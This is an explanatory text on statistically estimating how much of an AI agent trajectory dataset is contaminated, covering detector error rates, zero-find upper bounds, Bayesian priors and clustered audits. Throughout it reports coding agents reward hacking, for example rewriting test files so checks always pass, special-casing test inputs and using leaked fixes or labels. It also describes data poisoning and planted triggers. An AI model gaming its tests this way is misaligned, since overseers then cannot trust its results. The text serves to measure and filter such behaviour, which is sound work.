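# Estimating how much of a trajectory dataset is contaminated when the detectors make errors

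## Contaminated trajectories, detectors and their errors

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, opening files, calling tools and reading the results. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the prompt, the model's reasoning and actions, the tool outputs and the final result. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a coding agent's trajectory as every command, file inspection, test run, network access and edit that led to the finished code.

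Developers collect large numbers of trajectories and train models on them in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce trajectories that serve as demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the trajectories itself (usually called episodes or rollouts), an automatic grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Either kind of dataset can contain behaviour that nobody wants a model to learn. A trajectory is contaminated if it has such an unwanted property under a written definition.

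Reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task, is the property that most worries developers of coding agents. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists familiar forms, including modifying or deleting the tests and writing code that recognises the test inputs and treats them specially.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one such case in a small environment. The model receives two Python files. One holds an arithmetic puzzle (combine the given numbers, each used once, to reach a target) with a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test that checks the answer. The model can solve the puzzle and fill in the blank, or cheat by rewriting the test file so that the check always returns True. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and followed common practice by keeping only the 15,599 that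 passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190 trajectories, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally tampered with the check when it could not find a solution. The filter did not remove these trajectories because they passed the altered tests. The researchers could count them only because arithmetic gives an exact answer to compare with, which most agent tasks lack.

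"Contamination" also has an older use in machine learning, for benchmark questions and answers that leak into training data and inflate a model's scores. The two senses are distinct, but one case can involve both. Builders of software tasks usually clone a whole repository and reset it to a date before some bug was fixed. *Coding or Cheating?* studies agents that try to recover the real fix from what the clone still contains. In these cases the answer has leaked into the environment, but the trajectory counts as contaminated because of what the agent did with the answer.

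### What the rate counts

The contamination rate π is the fraction of trajectories in the dataset that are contaminated. Epidemiologists call the same quantity prevalence.

The share of contaminated trajectories depends first on how contamination is defined. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reported reward hacking rates of 82.5% on one task and 16.3% on another, where the data held no real signal to learn. On the second task, agents frequently read the test labels and used them to choose between candidate models. Under the judge's instructions, this did not count as hacking in itself if the submitted solution did not embody the leak and scored near chance on held-out data. A definition that counted every use of the labels would have given a higher rate from the same runs.

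The contamination rate depends just as much on the unit counted. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used a language model to judge separately each of the 166 code-writing calls in 42 hacked rollouts, so the same material can be counted as 42 units or 166. The gap is wider for longer trajectories. Those in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) average 26 turns. If ten out of 1,000 trajectories of that length are contaminated, the rate per trajectory is 1%. The rate per turn is 0.04% (10 in 26,000) if each of the ten contains a single turn of cheating, and 0.5% if half the turns in each involve cheating. The second pattern is quite plausible, because when agents in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory between games, a model that had cheated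 once was almost certain to cheat again.

A third way of counting weights each trajectory by its influence on training:

π_w = (sum of the weights of the contaminated trajectories) / (sum of all weights)

Length is the simplest weight, because in ordinary fine-tuning a longer text often contributes more to the training signal. If contaminated trajectories make up 0.126% of a dataset but are three times as long as the rest, they account for 0.38% of the weight. In reinforcement learning, the reward also matters. Under GRPO, which Khalifa and colleagues used, a trajectory's weight depends on how far its reward is from the average for attempts at the same task. A successful cheat on a puzzle that every other attempt fails therefore has a large effect on the model, while a cheat that earns the same reward as every other attempt has none. Length and reward are only stand-ins for influence, which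 is hard to measure directly, and the plain rate per trajectory remains the default here.

Even that default needs a stated denominator. When Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating on other coding problems, they divided by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise appear perfectly honest. Filtering a dataset also changes the denominator. If half of all attempts fail and the developer drops them, while every cheat passes, the contamination rate doubles even though the number of cheats stays the same.

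A fixed dataset has a definite contamination rate, which a complete and error-free review would determine. The process that produced the dataset also has a rate, which is the probability that its next run yields a contaminated trajectory. Suppose a complete and error-free review finds 1,260 contaminated trajectories in 1,000,000 independent runs. The dataset's rate is then exactly 0.126%, but the 95% interval for the process's rate is about 0.119% to 0.133%.

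That gap is small, and the larger problem is that the process changes. *The Verification Horizon* separates shortcuts that the environment leaves open, such as test files the agent can modify, from shortcuts that depend on how the agent looks for information, such as searching outside the environment for a published fix. Cleaning up the environment cannot fully remove the second kind, which can appear as the model improves. After the Qwen Team added a task-quality check and behaviour monitoring to its training, the share of benchmark tasks that its agent resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. An audit of trajectories from before that change would have been a poor guide to later ones. For someone deciding whether to train on an existing dataset, though, the rate to estimate is the one in that dataset.

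### Truth against flag

A dataset of a million trajectories is too large to read by hand, so researchers use detectors. A detector is any automatic procedure that flags suspect trajectories, such as a rule, a trained classifier, or a language model acting as judge. In Countdown-Code a rule is enough, because every cheat makes a forbidden edit to a file, and comparing the file with the original catches it. Cheating is harder to identify in realistic coding tasks. The Qwen Team's automated review marked tampering with the evaluation machinery in 8.25% of rollouts, tampering with tests in 3.69%, and overfitting to visible tests in 30%. The team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", and the percentages include every rollout the review marked, without confirmation that each was a cheat. The flagged fraction, q, is the share of trajectories that a detector flags, rightly or wrongly, and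 it can be much higher or lower than π.

Measuring how far off the detectors are requires establishing the truth for at least some trajectories. An audit selects trajectories through a known random procedure and gives each a reference label, which is treated as true. The label usually comes from careful human review, though reviewers may disagree about borderline cases.

Take a dataset of 1,000,000 trajectories and a detector that flags 80% of contaminated trajectories and 0.5% of clean ones. It flags 6,000. Suppose that the true contamination rate is 0.126%, a figure that the person running the detector would not have. Setting truth against flag then gives four groups:

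| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 1,006 (true positives, TP) | 252 (false negatives, FN) | 1,258 |
| Clean | 4,994 (false positives, FP) | 993,748 (true negatives, TN) | 998,742 |
| Total | 6,000 | 994,000 | 1,000,000 |

In round numbers there are 1,260 contaminated trajectories, of which the detector catches 1,000, and it raises 5,000 false alarms along the way. All the standard measures of a detector are ratios of these cells:

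| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (Se) | share of contaminated trajectories that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| Specificity (Sp) | share of clean trajectories that it leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.5% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of clean trajectories that it flags, 1 − Sp | FP / (TN + FP) | 0.5% |
| Precision | share of flagged trajectories that are contaminated | TP / (TP + FP) | 16.8% |
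| False omission rate | share of unflagged trajectories that are contaminated | FN / (FN + TN) | 0.025% |

Five out of six flags from a detector with 99.5% specificity are wrong because clean trajectories outnumber contaminated ones by almost 800 to 1. The detector's small error rate on clean trajectories therefore produces more flags than its high detection rate on contaminated ones. Taking the flagged fraction of 0.6% as the contamination rate would overstate contamination almost fivefold. A clean dataset of the same size would still yield about 5,000 flags.

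Sensitivity and specificity run along the rows of the table, so each describes the detector's behaviour on one kind of trajectory. They stay the same when π changes, as long as the kinds of cheating and the kinds of honest work stay the same too. Precision and the false omission rate run down the columns and mix the two kinds, which makes them depend on π. For precision the relation is

precision = Se × π / (Se × π + FPR × (1 − π))

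The same detector's precision would be about 95% at a contamination rate of 10%, but under 2% at a rate of 0.01%. Precision measured on a test set where half the examples are cheats is therefore almost useless for predicting precision on a dataset where one in 800 is.

The false omission rate, 0.025% in the running example, is the contamination rate that remains if a developer deletes everything the detector flagged. That deletion removes 4,994 clean trajectories and leaves 252 contaminated trajectories in the dataset. The contaminated ones are hard to find by hand, because a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged trajectories at random would find none of them about three times in four.

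### How much contamination changes a model

Whether a rate near 0.1% does any harm is an empirical question, and the experiments so far mostly stop well above it.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers wrong. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 questions per domain. For coding models trained on obviously wrong answers, the share of problematic responses was 49% with 90% incorrect data, 10% with half, and 3% with a tenth. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 4%, so 10% incorrect data did no visible harm there. The paper describes the effect of 10–25% incorrect data inconsistently, as "dramatically" degrading performance in the abstract and as insignificant in the results section. The coding figures fit the results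 section's description. In finance, the share of answers graded excellent fell from 89% for the original GPT-4o to 16% with 10% incorrect data, but without a model fine-tuned on entirely correct data, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop the wrong answers caused. The study covers only questions with answers, not agents' actions, and its lowest contamination rate is about 80 times the rate in the running example.

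Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did find an effect at smaller doses in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on a fixed set of clean instruction data, mixing in bad medical answers at levels from 50% down to 1%. They then measured dishonesty under pressure, or how often a model contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. At 1%, the increase over the original model was still about 30% for one model and 24% for another, only modestly less than at higher doses. They give no number in their discussion for the control without bad answers, so part of the increase could come from fine-tuning itself.

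*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study whose set-up they followed, does have that comparison. With 1% bad samples, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model and by over 30% relative to the clean control. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 8% relative to the original, and its deception on a separate test did not clearly rise until bad samples reached 30%. So 1% can be enough for some models and some measures. Both studies used single questions and answers with medical errors, and neither tested whether training on an agent's record of editing a test file has effects that spread in the same way.

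In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where more clean data makes a model's behaviour worse. In one experiment they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, each under a system prompt that openly asked for such behaviour. Under that prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 examples were hacks and the rest were honest answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate for the model trained on this mixture stayed at 4.5%.

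Another of their experiments points to the mechanism. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A student model trained on these poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. They suggest that the student couldn't link German to the name from the poisoned lists alone, because the name and the task always occurred together, whereas the clean lists included the task without the name. The effect vanished when they removed the name from the data. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned lists to produce the effect.

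Clarke and colleagues worked with small models, mostly short single-turn examples, and a trigger they had planted. They suggest that something similar could arise by accident when a developer pools the outputs of several specialised models, but they did not test this, and they did not train on long agent trajectories. The caution for audits still applies, because training a model on the flagged trajectories alone to see whether they do harm could give a falsely reassuring result.

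Countdown-Code comes closest to the case of an agent's own cheats. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to tamper. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others first on the 15,599 demonstrations, 1.2% of which were cheats. These models rarely cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but cheating peaked at 80–90% in two of them, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheats before fine-tuning one of those two and repeated the same reinforcement learning, its cheating stayed near zero throughout. This is good evidence that the 190 or so cheating trajectories caused the cheating, but it comes from small models on one single-turn toy puzzle, with a contamination rate ten times that of the running example.

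It is also unclear whether the harm depends on the fraction or the number of bad examples. Khalifa and colleagues held the dataset at 2,000 examples and found that cheating began later at 5% contamination than at 10% or 20%, which suggests that the fraction matters. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Souly and others in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, regardless of the amount of clean data. This makes the running example hard to judge. Apart from the work on 250 documents, none of the experiments described here found an effect at a rate as low as its 0.126%. But its 1,258 contaminated trajectories are about five times those 250 documents, and several times the number of cheats that changed the models in Countdown-Code.

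## Bounding the rate from a random sample, including when nothing is found

A carefully labeled random sample can bound the contamination rate without a detector. Suppose an auditor draws n trajectories at random, reads each one, and finds that k are contaminated. The natural estimate of π is k/n. When contamination is rare, k is often zero, and an estimate of zero is too low. At the running example's true rate of 0.126%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no contaminated trajectories 28% of the time. After such a sample, the auditor can still state an upper confidence bound. This limit is computed so that, over repeated audits, it falls below the true rate at most a stated share of the time (5% unless the text gives another figure).

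The calculations below assume that every reference label is correct and that the draws are independent. Clustered samples and audits that stop early break the independence assumption, and the next section covers them.

### The rule of three

If a fraction π of the trajectories is contaminated, one random draw is clean with probability 1 − π, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − π)^n. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for estimating how many database records meet a written criterion, gives the example of a sample of 1,000 at a true rate of 1%. Such a sample would contain no positives about once in 23,000 tries, so an auditor who finds none can dismiss a rate of 1%. A rate of 0.1% remains quite possible, because a sample of that size would then contain no positives 37% of the time.

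The bound is the rate at which an empty sample becomes just too unlikely to accept. For 95% confidence, the cut-off is a 5% chance:

(1 − π)^n = 0.05

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is the exact bound. Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − π) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small π, ln(1 − π) is very close to −π, which leaves

π ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the 95% bound of 3/n the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up, and 20 is 1 divided by the accepted 5% chance of error. At 90% confidence the bound is 2.3/n, from the logarithm of 10, and Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues use this version. At 99% it is 4.6/n, from the logarithm of 100. With 1,000 clean draws, the exact 95% bound is 0.299% and the rule of three gives 0.300%. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) say in *The First Positive* that the two bounds agree to the nearest percentage point once n exceeds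 30.

The rule became familiar in medicine after Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in 1983. During a boom in endoscopic surgery, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues saw surgeons claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), they wanted surgeons to keep 3/n in mind whenever a reported complication rate was zero.

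Running the formula backwards gives the number of clean draws an auditor needs to push the bound below a target:

| Target rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) derives the same 2,995 for the related problem of showing that a screening tool wrongly flags fewer than one human-written document in 1,000. A target ten times lower requires reading ten times as much, and a later section considers what audits of that size cost.

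These sample sizes are minimums because they suffice only if the audit finds nothing, and an audit can find contamination even in a dataset that meets the target. With 2,995 draws and a true rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% target, the audit finds nothing only 22% of the time. The true rate has to fall to about 0.0075% for the audit to have an 80% chance of finding nothing. For the running example's dataset, at 0.126%, that chance is 2.3%.

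Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, report both of these numbers for an audit of AI research agents, which tested whether a fresh agent could match a research result without seeing the experiments behind it. They ran 96 fresh agents on each of two tasks, and none succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate, allowing a 1% chance of error, was 4.68%, just under the 5% they had set in advance. But if the true success rate had been 1%, 96 attempts would have produced at least one success only 61.9% of the time. Finding no successes is therefore good evidence against a rate above 5% but weak evidence against a rate of 1%.

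### When the audit finds one, two or three

The same reasoning covers an audit with a few finds. For k contaminated trajectories in n draws, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer finds would have just a 5% chance. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published this method in 1934, and the zero-find formula is its simplest case. With one find, for instance, the bound solves

(1 − π)^n + n × π × (1 − π)^(n−1) = 0.05

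where the two terms are the probabilities of no finds and of exactly one. A computer solves this directly. For large n and small π the answer is again close to a constant divided by n:

| Contaminated trajectories found | Approximate 95% upper bound | Estimate for n = 1,000 | Bound for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.2% | 0.63% |
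| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.3% | 0.77% |

Each extra find raises the bound by more than 1/n, but the ratio of the bound to the estimate falls, from 4.7 with one find to 2.6 with three. An audit of 2,995 trajectories from the running example would find about four on average. Four finds give an estimate of 0.13% and a bound of 0.31%.

The interval in most introductory textbooks fails at counts this low. It is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed proportion. When p is zero, the square root is also zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues reject it because it would imply a certainty that the sample can't support. In 1,000 draws from the running example, this happens 28% of the time, so an interval with a nominal 95% confidence misses the true rate in at least 28% of audits.

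The formula still fails when there is one find. One find in 1,000 gives an interval from −0.10% to 0.30%, but a rate can't be negative. The one-sided version (with 1.645 in place of 1.96) gives an upper bound of 0.26%. At a true rate of 0.26%, an auditor would see one find or fewer about 26% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The formula treats the number of finds as if it followed a symmetrical bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the sample. When an audit expects only one or two finds, the distribution of counts is concentrated near zero with a long tail to the right, and a count that is low by chance also makes the estimated width too small.

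When a sample contains no contaminated trajectories, statistical software can report a higher upper bound than the rule of three. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a page in the guide to the program Prism, explains that a two-sided 95% interval reserves 2.5% for each side. The rate can't be below zero, so with zero finds the upper end is a 97.5% bound. For 1,000 clean draws, such software gives 0.37% and the rule of three gives 0.30%. Both figures are correct, the first at 97.5% confidence and the second at 95%.

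### Sampling from a finite dataset

The formula (1 − π)^n treats each draw as if the trajectory went back into the dataset afterwards. An auditor who never reads the same trajectory twice is in a slightly better position, because each clean trajectory removed leaves the contaminated ones as a larger share of the rest. The hypergeometric distribution describes this kind of sampling. If D of the N trajectories are contaminated, the chance that n draws without replacement miss all of them is

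(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with D factors in all

Each factor is the chance that one more contaminated trajectory lies among those the auditor did not read.

Suppose auditors read a random sample of 1,000 trajectories from a dataset of 10,000 and find no contamination. If the dataset contained D = 28 contaminated trajectories, the chance of finding none would be 5.2%, and with D = 29 it would be 4.7%. The 95% upper bound is therefore 28 contaminated trajectories, or 0.28% of the dataset. All 28 would be among the 9,000 unread trajectories, making up 0.31% of them. The binomial formula gives a slightly higher bound of 0.299%, which would allow 29 contaminated trajectories in the dataset.

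The relative difference between the two bounds grows with the share of the dataset that the auditor reads. If the auditor reads 5,000 of 10,000 trajectories and finds no contamination, the hypergeometric bound is 4 contaminated trajectories and the binomial bound is 5. After 9,000 clean trajectories, the bounds are 1 and 3. For 1,000 draws from the running example's million trajectories, they are 2,989 and 2,991, so the correction isn't worth making. The binomial bound is never lower than the hypergeometric bound, so using it for a finite dataset is conservative.

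It also remains the right bound for the process that produced the dataset, if the runs were independent. Even if all 10,000 trajectories were clean, the process could have a contamination rate of up to 0.03%.

Showing with high confidence that a dataset is entirely clean requires reading nearly all of it. If one of N trajectories is contaminated, a random sample of n misses it with probability 1 − n/N, so a 95% chance of catching it requires reading 95% of the dataset.

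### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level means that, whatever the true rate is, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound will fall below it in at most 5% of repeated audits, and often in far fewer. At the running example's rate of 0.126%, a sample of 1,000 can't give a bound that is too low, because the bound is 0.299% even when no contaminated trajectories are found. The share of bounds that are too low approaches 5% only for certain true rates, such as one just above 0.299%.

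Mandap and colleagues warn against reading a bound of 0.3% as a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. That reading can be far off. In a made-up example, 950 of 1,000 datasets have a contamination rate of 1.1% and the other 50 are clean. An auditor draws 299 trajectories from each dataset, which gives a bound of just under 1% if none is contaminated. By chance, the auditor finds no contamination in about 35 of the 950 contaminated datasets, and there is none to find in the 50 clean ones. The bound is wrong for those 35, which is 3.5% of all the audits and within the 5% that a 95% bound allows. But among the 85 audits that found nothing, it is wrong for 41%. The probability that a particular dataset's rate is below its bound depends on how common contaminated datasets are, which the confidence calculation doesn't take into account.

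Even if the expected count in another sample of the same size is at most 3, that sample could plausibly contain more than 3 contaminated trajectories, because the actual count varies around the expected one. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that an upper limit of 3 on the future count has only between 87.5% and 93.75% confidence, and they suggest a "Rule of Four" instead. If two equal samples from the same source contain three contaminated trajectories in total, the chance that all three are in the second sample is (1/2)^3, or 12.5%. The chance is 6.25% for four and about 3% for five. A developer who finds three contaminated trajectories after an earlier audit found none therefore has only weak evidence that the data have become worse.

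### Bayesian answers after zero finds

A Bayesian analysis does give a probability that the rate is below some limit. In exchange, the auditor has to say how probable different rates were before the audit. The usual way to express this is a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, whose density is proportional to π^(a−1) × (1 − π)^(b−1). It carries the same information as having already seen a contaminated trajectories among a + b. After an audit with k finds in n draws, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is

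(a + k) / (a + b + n)

and this is also the probability that the next trajectory drawn will be contaminated.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally probable. The posterior mean is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. After 1,000 clean draws, it is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. When nothing is found, the posterior's 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is very close to the rule of three's 3/n. An auditor who starts from a uniform prior can therefore say there is about a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n.

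But the uniform prior is only one of several that statisticians offer as "noninformative", meaning that they should have little effect on the result. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to rates near 0 and near 100%. Kerman, in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, argues that the conventional choices pull estimates towards the boundary or the middle, most strongly when events are few, and proposes Beta(⅓, ⅓). The table shows what these priors give after an audit of 1,000 trajectories with no finds, followed by three priors that do claim knowledge:

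| Prior | Mean after the audit | 95% limit after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Kerman, Beta(⅓, ⅓) | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Strong record of clean data, Beta(1, 1,995) | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| Rate near 1.2%, weakly held, Beta(1.2, 98.8) | 0.11% | 0.31% |
| Rate near 1.2%, strongly held, Beta(12, 988) | 0.60% | 0.91% |

The first three would be nearly indistinguishable with dozens of finds, but with none the limit varies by a factor of two, because the sample shows only that the rate is low, and how low depends on the prior. Before the audit, the uniform prior gives rates below 0.1% a probability of 0.1%, and the Jeffreys prior gives them 2%. The even more extreme Beta(0, 0) prior gives no usable answer when the sample contains no finds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback,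 2002) shows that a Beta(a, a) prior can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes if a is small enough.

The 1.2% in the last two rows is the share of cheats that Khalifa and colleagues found among o4-mini's passing solutions. Informative priors can therefore raise the limit as well as lower it. Under the bottom row's prior, the chance of finding nothing in a sample of 1,000 was only about one in 4,000, so an auditor who found nothing should doubt that the 1.2% figure applies to this dataset.

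### The dispute over informative priors

Winkler and colleagues argue that zero-find problems are where informative priors belong. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A standard contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk, which Winkler and colleagues find implausible as a summary of anyone's beliefs. They start from a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% probability that the new risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgements. After the 167 patients, the posterior has a mean of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

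They add that the supposedly neutral priors are no more objective. Those priors differ from one another, and each is symmetric and so puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, reached a related conclusion for radiation counts and similar measurements. He found no acceptable classical treatment of a zero count and turned to Bayesian methods, though he used formal default priors (uniform and reference) rather than expert judgement.

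Winkler and colleagues also argue that a cautious bound may not be cautious when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one child in 250,000. The probability that she had it is below 2% if the test's false positive rate is set to the rule of three's upper bound, and 100% if the rate is set to zero. They combined the screening record with expert opinion to get a posterior mean rate of 1 in 14,000, which gives a probability of about 5%. The upper bound was meant to be conservative, but it made the disorder look less likely. Overstating a contamination detector's false positive rate can likewise lower the estimate of contamination, because more of the flags look like false alarms.

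*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly objects that combining several such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies. Suppose a dataset pools ten equally large sources, and an auditor reads 100 trajectories from each and finds no contamination. The bound for each source is 2.95%, so averaging the bounds gives 2.95% for the whole dataset. Treating all 1,000 trajectories as one sample gives a bound of 0.30%.

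Tuyl and colleagues, by contrast, defend the uniform prior. They point out that only the uniform and Zellner priors, among the common noninformative ones, agree with the rule of three, and they also cite the uniform prior's sensible predictions about future samples. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) extends the defence to data with several categories, such as an audit that sorts trajectories by type of cheating and finds none of some types. He argues that a proposed "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some counts are zero, and that there is no need to replace the uniform prior.

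The contrast-agent example shows why informative priors need care. A Beta distribution that satisfies those two judgements must concentrate near zero, with half of its probability on risks below about one in 700 million. Few radiologists would agree with that. Beta(1, 665.7), which has the same mean but is less concentrated near zero, gives a limit of 0.36% after the same 167 patients, more than three times as high. Winkler and colleagues show this sensitivity and see it as a reason to choose the prior carefully. Two experts who agree on the average risk can therefore reach quite different limits from the same sample with no events, mostly because of how much probability their priors put near zero, which neither was asked about.

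How much this matters depends on who will use the answer. A developer deciding privately whether to spend more on filtering has good reason to use the results of earlier audits of the same pipeline, and the full posterior is more useful for that decision than a single worst case. A developer trying to convince an outsider that a dataset is clean has a stake in the result and also chooses the prior. The rule of three then has the advantage that anyone can check it from the sample size alone. It seems sensible to report it first and to present any analysis that uses an informative prior separately, with the evidence for that prior.

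*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors (2009)* suggests asking an expert only whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible. A similar question works for audits. With a Beta(1, b) prior and no contaminated trajectories found in n draws, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/(n + b), a formula that Winkler and colleagues credit to Jovanovic and Levy. After 1,000 clean draws, a developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% therefore needs b to be at least 1,995. That prior is equivalent to having already read nearly 2,000 comparable trajectories and found one contaminated, and an outsider can ask to see the record of that work.

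## Samples that are clustered, uneven or stopped early

The bounds so far treat every trajectory in a sample as separate evidence, but trajectories with a shared origin can be contaminated for the same reason. In reinforcement learning, developers run many attempts at the same task, and any of those attempts can exploit a loophole in the task's tests. A checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) that has learned a trick can repeat it across tasks. An environment with a faulty grader gives the same shortcut to every agent in it. Mandap and colleagues warn that a shared origin can invalidate the calculation behind the rule of three.

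Whether clustering affects the bound depends on how the auditor draws the sample. Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 trajectories, with 20 attempts at each of 50,000 tasks. An auditor who draws 10,000 trajectories at random from the full list and finds no contamination can claim an upper bound of 0.03% on the dataset's rate, even if all the contaminated trajectories come from a few tasks. Every set of 10,000 trajectories was equally likely to be drawn, so the chance of missing all the contaminated ones depends only on how many there are.

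Drawing whole tasks instead of individual attempts saves auditors work, because a reviewer must understand a task before judging an attempt at it. Reading 20 attempts at each of 500 tasks takes much less work than reading one attempt at each of 10,000. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains that vets sample herds first and then animals for a similar reason, to avoid visiting a large number of farms. However, 20 attempts at one task give the auditor less information than one attempt at each of 20 tasks. The same loss of information occurs when someone uses a dataset built from a few hundred tasks to predict the contamination rate on new tasks, however the auditor drew the sample.

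### What a clustered sample is worth

The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the members of a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = (variance between tasks) / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

For yes-or-no labels, ρ means that if one attempt at a task is contaminated, a second attempt at the same task is contaminated with probability π + ρ(1 − π). This is about 30% at the running example's rate of 0.126% and ρ = 0.3.

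The design effect, D, is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimated rate. With m trajectories from each task, every label brings its own variance plus a covariance with each of the other m − 1 labels from that task, and each covariance is ρ times the variance. This gives

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / D

For 10,000 trajectories from 500 tasks, 20 each, with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The effective sample size is about 1,490. If the auditor finds nothing, the 95% upper bound is 3/1,490, or 0.2%, instead of 0.03%. Other values of ρ give:

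| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound after no finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 5,130 | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 1,490 | 0.20% |
| 0.6 | 12.4 | 810 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 20 | 500 | 0.60% |

The design effect describes variances, but the zero-find bound depends on the chance of finding nothing, so using the first to adjust the second needs a check. Suppose a few tasks have a loophole, agents exploit it in 30% of their attempts at those tasks, and all other attempts are clean. Then ρ is almost exactly 0.3. Twenty attempts at a flawed task would almost never all be clean (0.7^20 is below 0.1%), so finding nothing in the audit is effectively the same as drawing 500 sound tasks. With 95% confidence, at most 0.6% of tasks are then flawed, so at most 30% of 0.6%, or 0.18%, of attempts are exploits. The design effect gives a slightly more cautious bound of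 0.20%.

This example also suggests that when cheating depends on loopholes in tasks, ρ is roughly how reliably an agent exploits a loophole when there is one. Measurements of ρ for contamination seem to be lacking, but Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it for task success. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. ρ ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 and was higher for GPT-5 at every level of difficulty. On questions that required combining several documents, it was between 0.50 and 0.71 across models. For comparison, Stevenson gives 0 to 0.05 as typical for non-communicable diseases in animals and calls values above 0.4 uncommon. If cheating is anywhere near as consistent as success, the lower rows of the table are the realistic ones.

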